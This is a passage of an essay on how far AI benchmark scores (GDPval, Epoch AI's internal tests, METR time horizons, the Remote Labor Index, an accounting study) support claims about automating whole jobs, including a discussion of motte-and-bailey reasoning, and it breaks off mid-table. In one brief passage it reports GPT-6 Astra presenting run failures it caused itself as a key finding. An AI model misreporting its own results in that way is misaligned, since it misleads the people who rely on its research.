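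The GDPval results support this objection, though by less than the raw prices suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on a task costs $361 on average and that GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper, which makes its fee about 76 cents. But someone has to check the work, at an average cost of $86, and redo it if it isn't good enough. They assume that this happens whenever GPT-5's work doesn't beat the professional's, or 61% of the time. The expected cost is then

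$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307.

GPT-5 therefore saves about $54 per task, and the professional's work costs 1.18 times as much as using GPT-5, instead of 474 times. By the same formula, a model would cover its costs if it beat the professional on only about 24% of tasks. So a model can fall well short of parity and still save money, as long as someone competent checks its work.

The real saving could be larger, because the calculation assumes the professional redoes entries that were usable but weaker, and it leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's own work. It could also be much smaller, because Patwardhan and colleagues don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes. One extra $20,000 error in every 370 tasks would cancel the $54 saving.

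The same applies to the firm's minutes. Suppose an assistant costs $30 in wages per meeting and the model costs $1. Adding the error costs from the table above brings the totals to $55 for the assistant and $103 for the model, so the model's lower price doesn't make up for its severe errors. If a severe error cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, the totals would be $40 and $28, and the firm would do better with the model.

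Speed can matter more than price. A director who must make a decision in ten minutes may find rough notes now more useful than excellent minutes at five o'clock. The deadline on the claim sheet can account for this, as long as minutes that arrive late count as a failure.

So the objection is right about what a firm should use, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as the assistants. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses the term "efficiency gain" only when a method passes a non-inferiority test and also uses less of some resource. That is too strict as a rule for buying software, since a firm may sensibly give up some quality to save money, but it does rule out treating a low price as evidence of quality. A firm that makes this trade can say that the model's minutes may be up to 8 points worse and that the saving is worth it.

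The firm should also ask who the model's mistakes would harm. It keeps the wages it saves, but a wrong deadline may harm a client who never agreed to the risk. If the firm leaves the client's losses out of the calculation, it will overestimate the value of using the model.

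## What a result on tasks says about a job

Suppose the model's minutes pass every test the firm has set. The owner might reason that a secretary writes minutes, letters and reports, so a model that writes them well can do her job. For that to follow, four more things have to be true:

- These tasks take up most of the secretary's hours, not just most of the lines in her job description.
- The firm can take them away from her without making the rest of her job harder.
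- Somebody gives the model the background it needs and checks what it produces.
- The model's work stays good over days or weeks, not only over one short task.

Any of these four conditions can be false even if the test results are sound. A typing service that receives fifty recordings a day from strangers might come close to meeting all four, but the secretary's job probably fails at least two.

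### Counting hours instead of duties

A job description can give one line each to a duty that takes five minutes a week and a duty that takes two days. If a model does six of a secretary's ten duties well, and those six take 12 hours of her 40-hour week, it covers 60% of her duties but only 30% of her time. Counting duties can also understate how much of the job a model covers, since a single duty such as typing up recordings might fill most of the week.

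The bankers, consultants and lawyers in Mercor's survey spent less than half their time on the core activities of their jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Mollick adds that this definition excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

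Anthropic measures how much of its own research work Claude leads, weighting each task by the time a person would need for it. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Weighting by time is the right approach for a claim about jobs. But "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. The 26% therefore doesn't measure the share of hours that Anthropic's staff no longer have to work.

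### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid some of the guesswork by testing models on tasks its own staff do. Epoch AI began doing this when Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried to get the best available agents to do his job. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

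Epoch marked the work against the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

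Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. But most employees' first drafts also need some revision, and the models got no comments to respond to. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the models can't do these tasks unsupervised than that they are useless for them.

The 65% also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. If a tester drops each task once a model masters it, the average score can stay at 65% for years while the model takes over more and more of the job. A firm can track the whole job by keeping mastered tasks in its calculation, weighted by the hours they used to take.

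Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met this one employer's standard for employees. That includes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though they top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Epoch is a small organisation that does an unusual kind of work, and 11 tasks are a small sample even of that work. The researchers rightly limited their conclusion about the October models to Epoch, writing that they "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". An insurance office could run the same kind of test and get a very different result.

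### When one task feeds the next

A secretary who writes the minutes of a meeting may notice that two people left with different ideas of the deadline, and phone them. If a model writes the minutes, perhaps nobody notices. The firm saves an hour of typing but loses the phone call, which it didn't know was part of the secretary's job.

In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test in which it only had to interpret clean data would have missed this error, because the faulty interpretation resulted from its earlier mistake in setting up the experiment.

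Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested models on a research project from beginning to end. The models had to discover a new way of training AI that would match the gains from a method in a recent paper they had not seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the gain. Yet Owen and Bye accept that AI can already do many parts of such a project, including programming, preparing data and improving a system against a defined measure.

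The comparison is demanding because researchers mostly publish the methods that work, so a typical human project would probably also fall short of this one. It is also only one example, but it gives a reason to doubt that being able to do most of the steps on a list means a model can do a research project.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) draws on tasks that the company's researchers had actually given to agents. OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in.

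| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model). An overall average describes neither kind of work well.

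The average can also rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, and the success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If one task in ten is a training check, the average is 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to four in ten, the average rises to 47%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better delegation may account for some of the increase. A change in the mix could also make the average understate improvement, because people tend to give harder work to an agent they have come to trust.

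The figures cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate to agents. In interviews, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

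An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very valuable if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, so the exact number means little, but people who thought the agents useless would be unlikely to have given that answer.

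### More code than releases

Workers who finish more tasks don't necessarily produce more of what customers want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the work behind each release and that the other 64%, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, takes as long as before. The time needed for a release falls to

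0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, it could make only 56% more.

The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result, not a measurement, and the 180% is the upper end of the researchers' estimates. Some of the extra code may also have made releases larger, and some may have been code that nobody needed. Even so, someone who knew only how much more code the programmers were writing would have badly overestimated how much more software they were releasing.

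### What context and checking cost

Test designers usually prepare the background information a model needs, and in a real office someone has to do that work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour test task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A firm would have to record what a secretary knows about the team before a model could use that knowledge.

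Checking also takes time. Suppose models can do 60% of the hours in a job, and checking their work takes a quarter of the time people took to do it. Checking then uses 15% of the original hours, so the firm saves 45%, not 60%. In the GDPval study, checking a model's work cost about a quarter as much as having a professional do the task. If the checker also has to redo a fifth of the work from scratch, that takes another 12% of the original hours, and the saving falls to 33%.

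A saving of 45% doesn't replace any one secretary, because each still has 55% of her work to do. But a company with 20 secretaries could cover the same work with 11, so nine may lose their jobs even though the model can't do a secretary's whole job. Whether they do depends on whether the company finds other work for them and whether it can divide the remaining work among fewer people. A firm with only one secretary would have to keep her full-time unless she agreed to go part-time.

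Someone also has to be able to check the work. An experienced secretary can glance at the minutes and see that a decision is missing, but an owner who has dismissed her may have to listen to the whole recording to find that out. Checking would then take far more than a quarter of the time.

### Small errors over long jobs

Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If nobody catches mistakes along the way, the chance of a good result is

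0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps will still fail about a third of 20-step tasks. If a checker corrects four out of five mistakes at each step, the error rate per step drops to 0.4% and the chance of a good result rises to 92%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects its own. Many agents do correct their mistakes, as people do, so the real success rate may be higher.

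A benchmark called ORGWorld tests models over simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%. Much smaller differences in how reliably models get through each hour can compound into gaps this large, so the low-scoring models aren't necessarily incompetent. A model with a 96% chance of getting through each hour would complete 69% of nine-hour days, while one with an 84% chance would complete 21%.

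### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The model usually finishes much faster than the person did.

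METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A model's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks fell into which group would get far more out of the model than its average success rate suggests.

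METR (2026) wrote in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and without enough failures it is difficult to estimate the 50% point. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more when few hard tasks remain. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

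A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any job, and METR explicitly rejects that reading. Its tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs are messier. The human times also came from people who were new to the projects. Even in programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was far shorter when maintainers judged its code than when automatic tests did.

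A model doesn't need a one-year time horizon to do a year's work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A clerk who processes separate claims all year may never have a task that takes longer than an hour. The horizon matters much more when the job is a year's work on one complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

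### Benchmark horizons and work inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The horizon here is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and Naam infers recent benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index. For 1 September 2026, the inferred horizon for the leading models is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data (a ratio of 133) and 9 minutes in Google's (a ratio of 177). Part of that gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches them.

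OpenAI's October success rates make the 12 minutes believable. If we place the two groups of tasks near the middle of their ranges, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's kind of curve through their success rates of 46% and 35%, it reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. This is very rough with only two points, but it shows how much the agents' horizon depends on whether their user can tolerate failure half the time or only a fifth of the time.

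Naam concludes that real work is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. The comparison supports this, but the exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on horizons that nobody measured directly. Researchers may also have given the agents some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Changing the judge was enough to shrink one model's horizon sixfold, so at least part of the gap probably comes from stricter standards for finished work rather than longer or more complicated tasks.

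### When longer work isn't harder

Time horizons rest on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. This didn't hold on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models' success stayed flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. Models could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

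This finding has two weaknesses. The best model in that analysis succeeded on only 38 of the 240 projects, so each group of projects of similar length contained few successes. The index also mixes very different kinds of work. A longer animated film may well be harder to make than a shorter one, even if length is a poor guide to whether an animation project is harder than a music project.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compared two ways AI might improve at tasks. In "crashing waves", models suddenly go from failing to succeeding at a narrow band of tasks of a given length, then move on to longer ones. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually at many tasks at once, both short and long. The study found mostly a rising tide, based on thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on text-based tasks from many occupations.

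These results conflict less than they seem to. METR's tasks come from a few related fields, so length is a fair guide to difficulty there. Length is a weaker guide across a whole economy, where tasks differ more in other ways that make them hard, such as whether they involve sound or depend on unwritten knowledge. An employer would therefore learn little about a mixed job from a model's time horizon, and could learn more from the model's success rate on each kind of task in that job.

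### How quickly scores could change jobs

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Even if a model scores higher, the firm still has to decide who will sign the minutes, move years of knowledge into its files, and reassure the client who wants a person to be responsible before it can stop employing someone to take them. The difference between the growth in code and the growth in releases is what we would expect if the rest of an organisation adapts slowly.

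They also see a growing gap between models' performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. METR's November update gives similar evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a job's remaining hours are mostly spent on open-ended work, better scores on programming tests won't necessarily reduce them.

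Others expect that as scores rise, models will soon be able to do most of the work in many jobs. Hong and colleagues think that AI's economic impact has lagged because work that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs a person to fix it, and that firms will hand over one task after another as models meet all the requirements. The way errors accumulate over long tasks supports their view. Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 0.5% raises the chance of completing 20 steps without an error from 67% to 90%. A firm might see little benefit from models for years, then find them good enough to use after what looks like a minor improvement.

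AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to open-ended ones.

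Slow change is most plausible in established organisations, because their staff, contracts and habits are organised around people doing the work. A new firm can organise its work around models from the first day and take customers from a firm that can't. Fast change is most plausible for jobs made up of short tasks that are easy to check. It is less plausible for the secretary, unless models also get better at the parts of her job that nobody has tested.

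Checking the model's work matters to both arguments. If checking takes a quarter of the time the work originally took, a model that does 90% of the hours saves 67.5% of them, and a model that does all of them still leaves a person with 25%. To eliminate this checking time, the firm has to trust the model enough to stop checking, which requires evidence about rare and costly errors as well as a high average score. The firm also has to decide who is responsible for errors in the minutes.

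## Spotting and preventing shifts between narrow and broad claims

A firm that wants to replace a secretary with a model needs evidence about her whole job. It usually has only a test score and a headline that presents the score as evidence about the job. When someone questions the headline, its defenders can point to the score, which is accurate, and the headline continues to circulate. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of move the motte-and-bailey.

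### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The *motte* is a mound with a stone tower on it. The *bailey* is the land around it, enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. People want to live in the bailey because the tower is dark and damp. The ditch can stop a few attackers, but when a large force comes, the inhabitants retreat to the tower until the attackers give up, then move back out.

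In an argument, the bailey is a claim that someone wants to make but can't defend well, and the motte is a duller claim that is easy to defend. Shackel was criticizing postmodernist thinkers such as Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is already power, and also that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. The first remark is startling if "truth" has its ordinary meaning, but hardly anyone would deny that power has a lot to do with a set of procedures. Shackel replaces each "truth" in a passage of Foucault's with the definition and finds that the passage is no longer exciting.

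Foucault's defenders dispute this reading, but the crossing-out test is useful either way. For example, the main score on the Remote Labor Index is called the "automation rate". Most people would assume this means the share of freelance work that clients now give to machines. It is actually the share of 240 old projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. With that definition written in, "AI has reached an automation rate of 41%" is still an impressive result, but it no longer suggests that any client has stopped hiring freelancers.

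### A doctrine, not a fallacy

In a 2014 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel says the motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, although people often call it a fallacy or a form of *equivocation* (using one word in two senses). A doctrine is a body of claims, and it can include a narrow claim and a broad one without anybody arguing from one to the other. A fallacy is an invalid argument, so it occurs when somebody does argue from the narrow claim to the broad one, as in "the model matched six temps on these transcripts, so it writes minutes as well as people do".

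A listener can't always find the fault in a single statement, because a statement like "It matched six temps" may be true. The listener has to compare the claims the speaker relies on before, during and after a challenge.

Some shifts between narrow and broad claims depend on equivocation, which is using the same words in two senses. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives the example "reality is socially constructed". This can mean, uncontroversially, that people see the world through categories they learn from their society, so one person may call a colour green and another blue. It can also mean that there is no world independent of us. But a speaker can move from "AI can do accounting" to "it did these four accounting tasks" without using any word in two senses.

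Shackel considers the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a blog post on the original paper, lists that passage among the stronger claims complicated by obscurities in his account. The passage is certainly too strong for claims about AI. If an enthusiast can defend "AI writes minutes as well as people" only by retreating to the narrow claim about the six temps, the enthusiast lacks good evidence for the broad claim. The broad claim may still be true, and a better test might support it.

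Three other manoeuvres look similar.

| | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | The claim, which shrinks under challenge and then grows back | "It writes minutes as well as people." "I mean, as well as six temps." A week later: "It writes minutes as well as people." |
| Equivocation | The meaning of a word partway through an argument | "Minutes" means a list of decisions in the test and a formal record in the sales pitch |
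| Moving the goalposts | The standard, once somebody has met it | "It matched the temps, but it only counts if it matches the senior secretary." |
| No true Scotsman | The boundary of a group, to save a generalisation from a counterexample | "No model can write real minutes." "This one did." "Then those weren't real minutes." |

Someone who moves the goalposts should first admit that the model met the old standard. Someone who talks about "real minutes" should define them in a way that doesn't depend on who wrote them. When someone uses a motte-and-bailey, switching between a broad claim and a narrow one, the best reply is to ask which claim they will stand by. If they choose the narrow claim and stick to it, they have made an ordinary correction and deserve no criticism.

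### Two headlines from one benchmark

After the first results on the Remote Labor Index, the United Nations University wrote that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". Eight months after those results, The Decoder published *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Both headlines turn a score on the benchmark's tasks into a claim about remote or freelance work in general, even though the first suits sceptics and the second suits enthusiasts.

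The first headline came from a test of six agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly from one website. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects. According to Mazeika and colleagues, three evaluators looked at each piece of work for an average of 11 minutes, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Freelance projects like these are a much narrower category than "remote work", which also includes answering customers' calls, managing a team and doing payroll.

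Even for these projects, the 97% figure depends on counting every project equally. Manus, the best agent, completed six cheap projects worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so it failed at almost 99% of the work by dollar value.

The second headline was based on one model, Claude Fable 5. The next best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, so "AI agents" is too broad. The 16% was also provisional. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 when results were available for only 218 projects, 35 of them successful. The Decoder points out that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on three of them. "Freelance jobs" is also ambiguous, since a job can be a single project, such as designing a logo, or a person's whole occupation.

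More accurate headlines would have been shorter than the originals:

- Best AI agent matches professionals on 6 of 240 freelance projects
- Claude Fable 5 matches professionals on 35 of 218 freelance projects

The best score on the same index has reached 41.3%, so a sceptic who accepted the 97% as a fact about remote work ought to accept that AI can now do 41% of it. The sceptic could fairly object that 240 mostly visual projects can't represent remote work, but that objection applied equally in 2025. Enthusiasts who dismissed the 2.5% as unrepresentative ought to dismiss the 41.3% for the same reason.

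Both articles give the correct figures further down. UNU then says the 2.5% "is for the easy stuff", arguing that the researchers left out work that is even harder to automate. Mazeika and colleagues did leave out work with clients and teams, but they did so because it didn't fit a standardised test.

The team behind the index has also made broad claims. One caption in its paper presents the 2.5% as showing that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond" models' capabilities. Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* quotes Jason Hausenloy, a member of the team, as saying that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy". When the score rose in July, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing".

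The paper supports this step by noting that its projects took people about as long, on average, as a random sample of jobs on the website, and that they cover a much wider variety of work than earlier benchmarks. But projects can match the market in length and variety and still be unusually hard or easy for AI. The paper also warns that an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people on the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out, and that warning applies equally to a score of 2.5%.

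### A title and its caveats

Mercor's study of 12 accountants is titled *Human Baselines for Benchmarks: AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants*, but its text qualifies almost every word of the subtitle.

| In the title | In the study |
|---|---|
| AI | Claude Opus 5 and other leading models. Some cheap and open-weight models still scored below the average accountant |
| Outperforms | Higher scores in less time on four simplified month-end tasks |
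| Junior | Licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average |
| Accountants | Twelve people working without AI and without colleagues |

The article makes its claim in three versions, each narrower than the last. The title is about accountants. A sentence near the top is about "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks", which still covers thousands of tasks that nobody tested. The results cover only four tasks. Barton then explains that these four happened to test what models do best, such as searching through files and following instructions closely, and left out skills such as talking to clients and asking the right questions.

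The caveats clear Barton of hiding anything. They come early, in plain language, and include an explicit statement that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable. Barton included them without being pressed, so this isn't the retreat under attack that Shackel describes.

The title is harder to excuse. Far more people see a title than read the article, and Mercor considered not publishing at all for fear that people would misinterpret the results. Having foreseen the problem, it could have called the article "AI Beats 12 Accountants on Four Month-End Tasks". Even the title that the page gives to search engines, "Frontier Models Outscore CPAs", is a little better, because "outscore" at least suggests a test. (CPAs are licensed accountants.)

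Writers who state a caveat also have to limit their conclusions to fit it. Barton concludes that the data suggest substantial changes and productivity gains in accounting in the coming years, even if models stopped improving today. That may well be right, but it depends on how much of an accountant's time goes to work like the four tasks and how easily firms could hand that work to models, neither of which the study measured.

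### Four checks on an argument

A reader can check for a slide like this in a few minutes:

1. Write the narrow claim and the broad claim next to each other.
2. Find out which one the conclusion needs.
3. Ask what evidence would refute each.
4. See whether the speaker goes back to the broad claim after conceding the narrow one.

Hinchcliffe's article on the "looming labor cliff" is a good test case because it is more careful than most. It makes a narrow claim, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a selected set of freelance projects, and a broad one, that AI may take over office work faster than societies can create new work for people.

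The article's call for executives and governments to act now depends on the broad claim. A recount of the evaluators' verdicts could refute the narrow claim, but refuting the broad one would take evidence about employment, such as several years in which scores rose while designers and analysts kept their jobs or found similar ones.

Hinchcliffe warns that the score doesn't mean 41.3% of the world's jobs will go, and that it may not keep doubling roughly every three months until 2030. It can't do so for long, because a score of 41.3% can double only once more without passing 100%. But the article then returns to the broad claim without new evidence, calling the trend "more than adequate" for extrapolating "some major insights".

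This doesn't invalidate the whole article, which also presents a model of the global labour market. The warning depends on that model's assumptions about how employers will behave, so a reader deciding whether to believe it should spend more time on those assumptions than on the 41.3% figure.

### When a new definition is fair

Changing the definition of a task after seeing a result is sometimes the right thing to do. Four questions help to separate an improvement from an excuse:

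- Has the critic conceded the old result first?
- Would the reason for the change be just as good if the other side had won?
- Do professionals have to meet the new criterion too?
- Has anyone rescored the old systems under the new definition?

The critics who judged Microsoft's 2018 translations by the article instead of by the sentence do well on all four. Läubli and colleagues found that human translations had no clear advantage in conveying the meaning of single sentences, which supported Microsoft's result at that level. People read news as articles, whether a human or a machine translated it. The critics put the human translations through the same test and used Microsoft's original machine translations.

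A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models already get nearly everything right on it. Replacing it with a harder test is reasonable, but people then quote the low scores on the new test and ignore the models' success on the old one.

The new test may also be too hard for professionals. Barton writes that whole groups of experts now spend dozens of hours creating some benchmark tasks, and that anyone attempting such a task would need comparable support and a comparable amount of time. Barton welcomes this, arguing that the most valuable work for AI may be work that people can't do, just as cars are valuable because nobody can run at 60 miles an hour. It is sensible to measure such work, but a model's failure on one of these tasks doesn't show that it is worse than an accountant, who might fail too.

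If test questions have leaked into a model's training, a critic can fairly refuse to count the score, as a teacher would with a pupil who had seen the exam paper. The critic accepts the score but denies that it measures the ability. The critic should then either produce evidence of a leak or ask for a retest with new questions. People should take the retest too, in case the new questions are harder. If the model does about as well as before, the critic should drop the complaint.

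Testers can make such complaints less likely. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and report that nobody can find any of the project descriptions with a search engine. For the few projects where part of the human's work is online, they block the websites that host it.

The hardest case is the claim "That was never real understanding." In a discussion of AI and mathematics contests, one commenter cited researchers at Apple who had tested models on altered versions of the GSM8K school problems. According to the commenter, the researchers concluded that the models can't reason mathematically and only match patterns. Altered problems are a fair test because someone who understands a sum about apples should be able to do the same sum about pears, and a tester can check whether schoolchildren can.

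Saying that a model doesn't understand becomes an excuse when no result could count against the claim. A critic of the model's minutes might say that it doesn't understand the meeting because it can't tell that two people left with different deadlines in mind. A tester can check whether the model and the secretary each notice this. If the critic can't name anything that would show understanding, the objection may be a serious point about minds, but it isn't about capability and won't help the firm decide who should write the minutes.

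The first question is for people who accepted the test until a model passed it. A critic who said all along that the test had nothing to do with understanding has no change of position to justify.

### A disputed bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, about a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano's estimate depended on how the task was defined, since he gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests.

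Christiano and Yudkowsky had also worded their forecasts differently. Christiano's was about an AI built before the contest in which it won gold. Yudkowsky discovered that the challenge on which they had based the question required the AI to be open source before the contest began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his 16% probability that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

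This left a gap. If a model built in January 2025 got a gold-medal score on the 2024 paper, it would have the ability but wouldn't have existed before that contest.

This case came up on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Its question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either forecaster acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, one trader wanted to test OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 Olympiad problems and argued that a gold should count as long as the model had never seen them. Another, who had bet on no, replied that the model had to predate the contest. A third pointed out that a model trained after the contest might have seen the problems and the answers. Someone else worried that one of the forecasters would eventually say he had been right in spirit but wrong on the exact wording.

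Christiano settled it in a comment months before the 2025 contest. He ruled that only that contest would now count, because his criterion had been an AI built before the IMO, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree. In another comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he defended this wording as more precise. It avoided arguments over whether a model was overfitted to known problems, and Yudkowsky had never corrected it. Google and OpenAI both reached gold at that July's contest, so the choice of wording mattered much less than the traders had feared.

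Christiano was ruling on his own bet, and the ruling slightly favoured him because it removed one way his low forecast could turn out wrong. A neutral referee would have been better. But he had written the criterion down three years earlier, his reason didn't depend on which side he had taken, and he ruled before anyone knew the result.

The open-source condition could have made a bigger difference than the dates. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) keeps that condition. Its forecasters at one point expected the medal in August 2026, more than a year after Google and OpenAI reached gold.

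### Keeping the scope attached

In the Olympiad dispute, Christiano and Yudkowsky each had a definition, but neither covered a new model taking an old exam. Testers can find such gaps by inventing two or three awkward results before the test, deciding how each would count, and adding those decisions to the claim sheet. For the minutes, one such result might be that the model ties with the assistants overall but gets a deadline wrong in the only meeting where a contract was at stake.

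The sheet should also name the person who will decide anything it doesn't cover, preferably someone with no stake in the answer. In the firm, that person shouldn't be the owner, who wants to save a salary, or the secretary, who could lose the job.

Definitions will still change, so each version needs a number and a date. Manifold's page lists its changes, including one from July 2024 that replaced "by 2025" with "by the end of 2025", which could move the deadline by a year. A tester who changes the definition should rerun the old systems or, if that isn't possible or is too expensive, plot the old and new scores as separate lines.

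The safest headline puts the name of the test next to the number. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the July result as a rise from 2.5% to 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, even though he co-founded Anthropic, which made the winning model, and so had an incentive to exaggerate. Readers who don't know the index can look it up, whereas "16 percent of freelance jobs" gives them no sign that there is a test to look up.

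Finally, each step to a broader claim needs its own argument. For the accounting study, the steps might look like this.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the step before |
|---|---|
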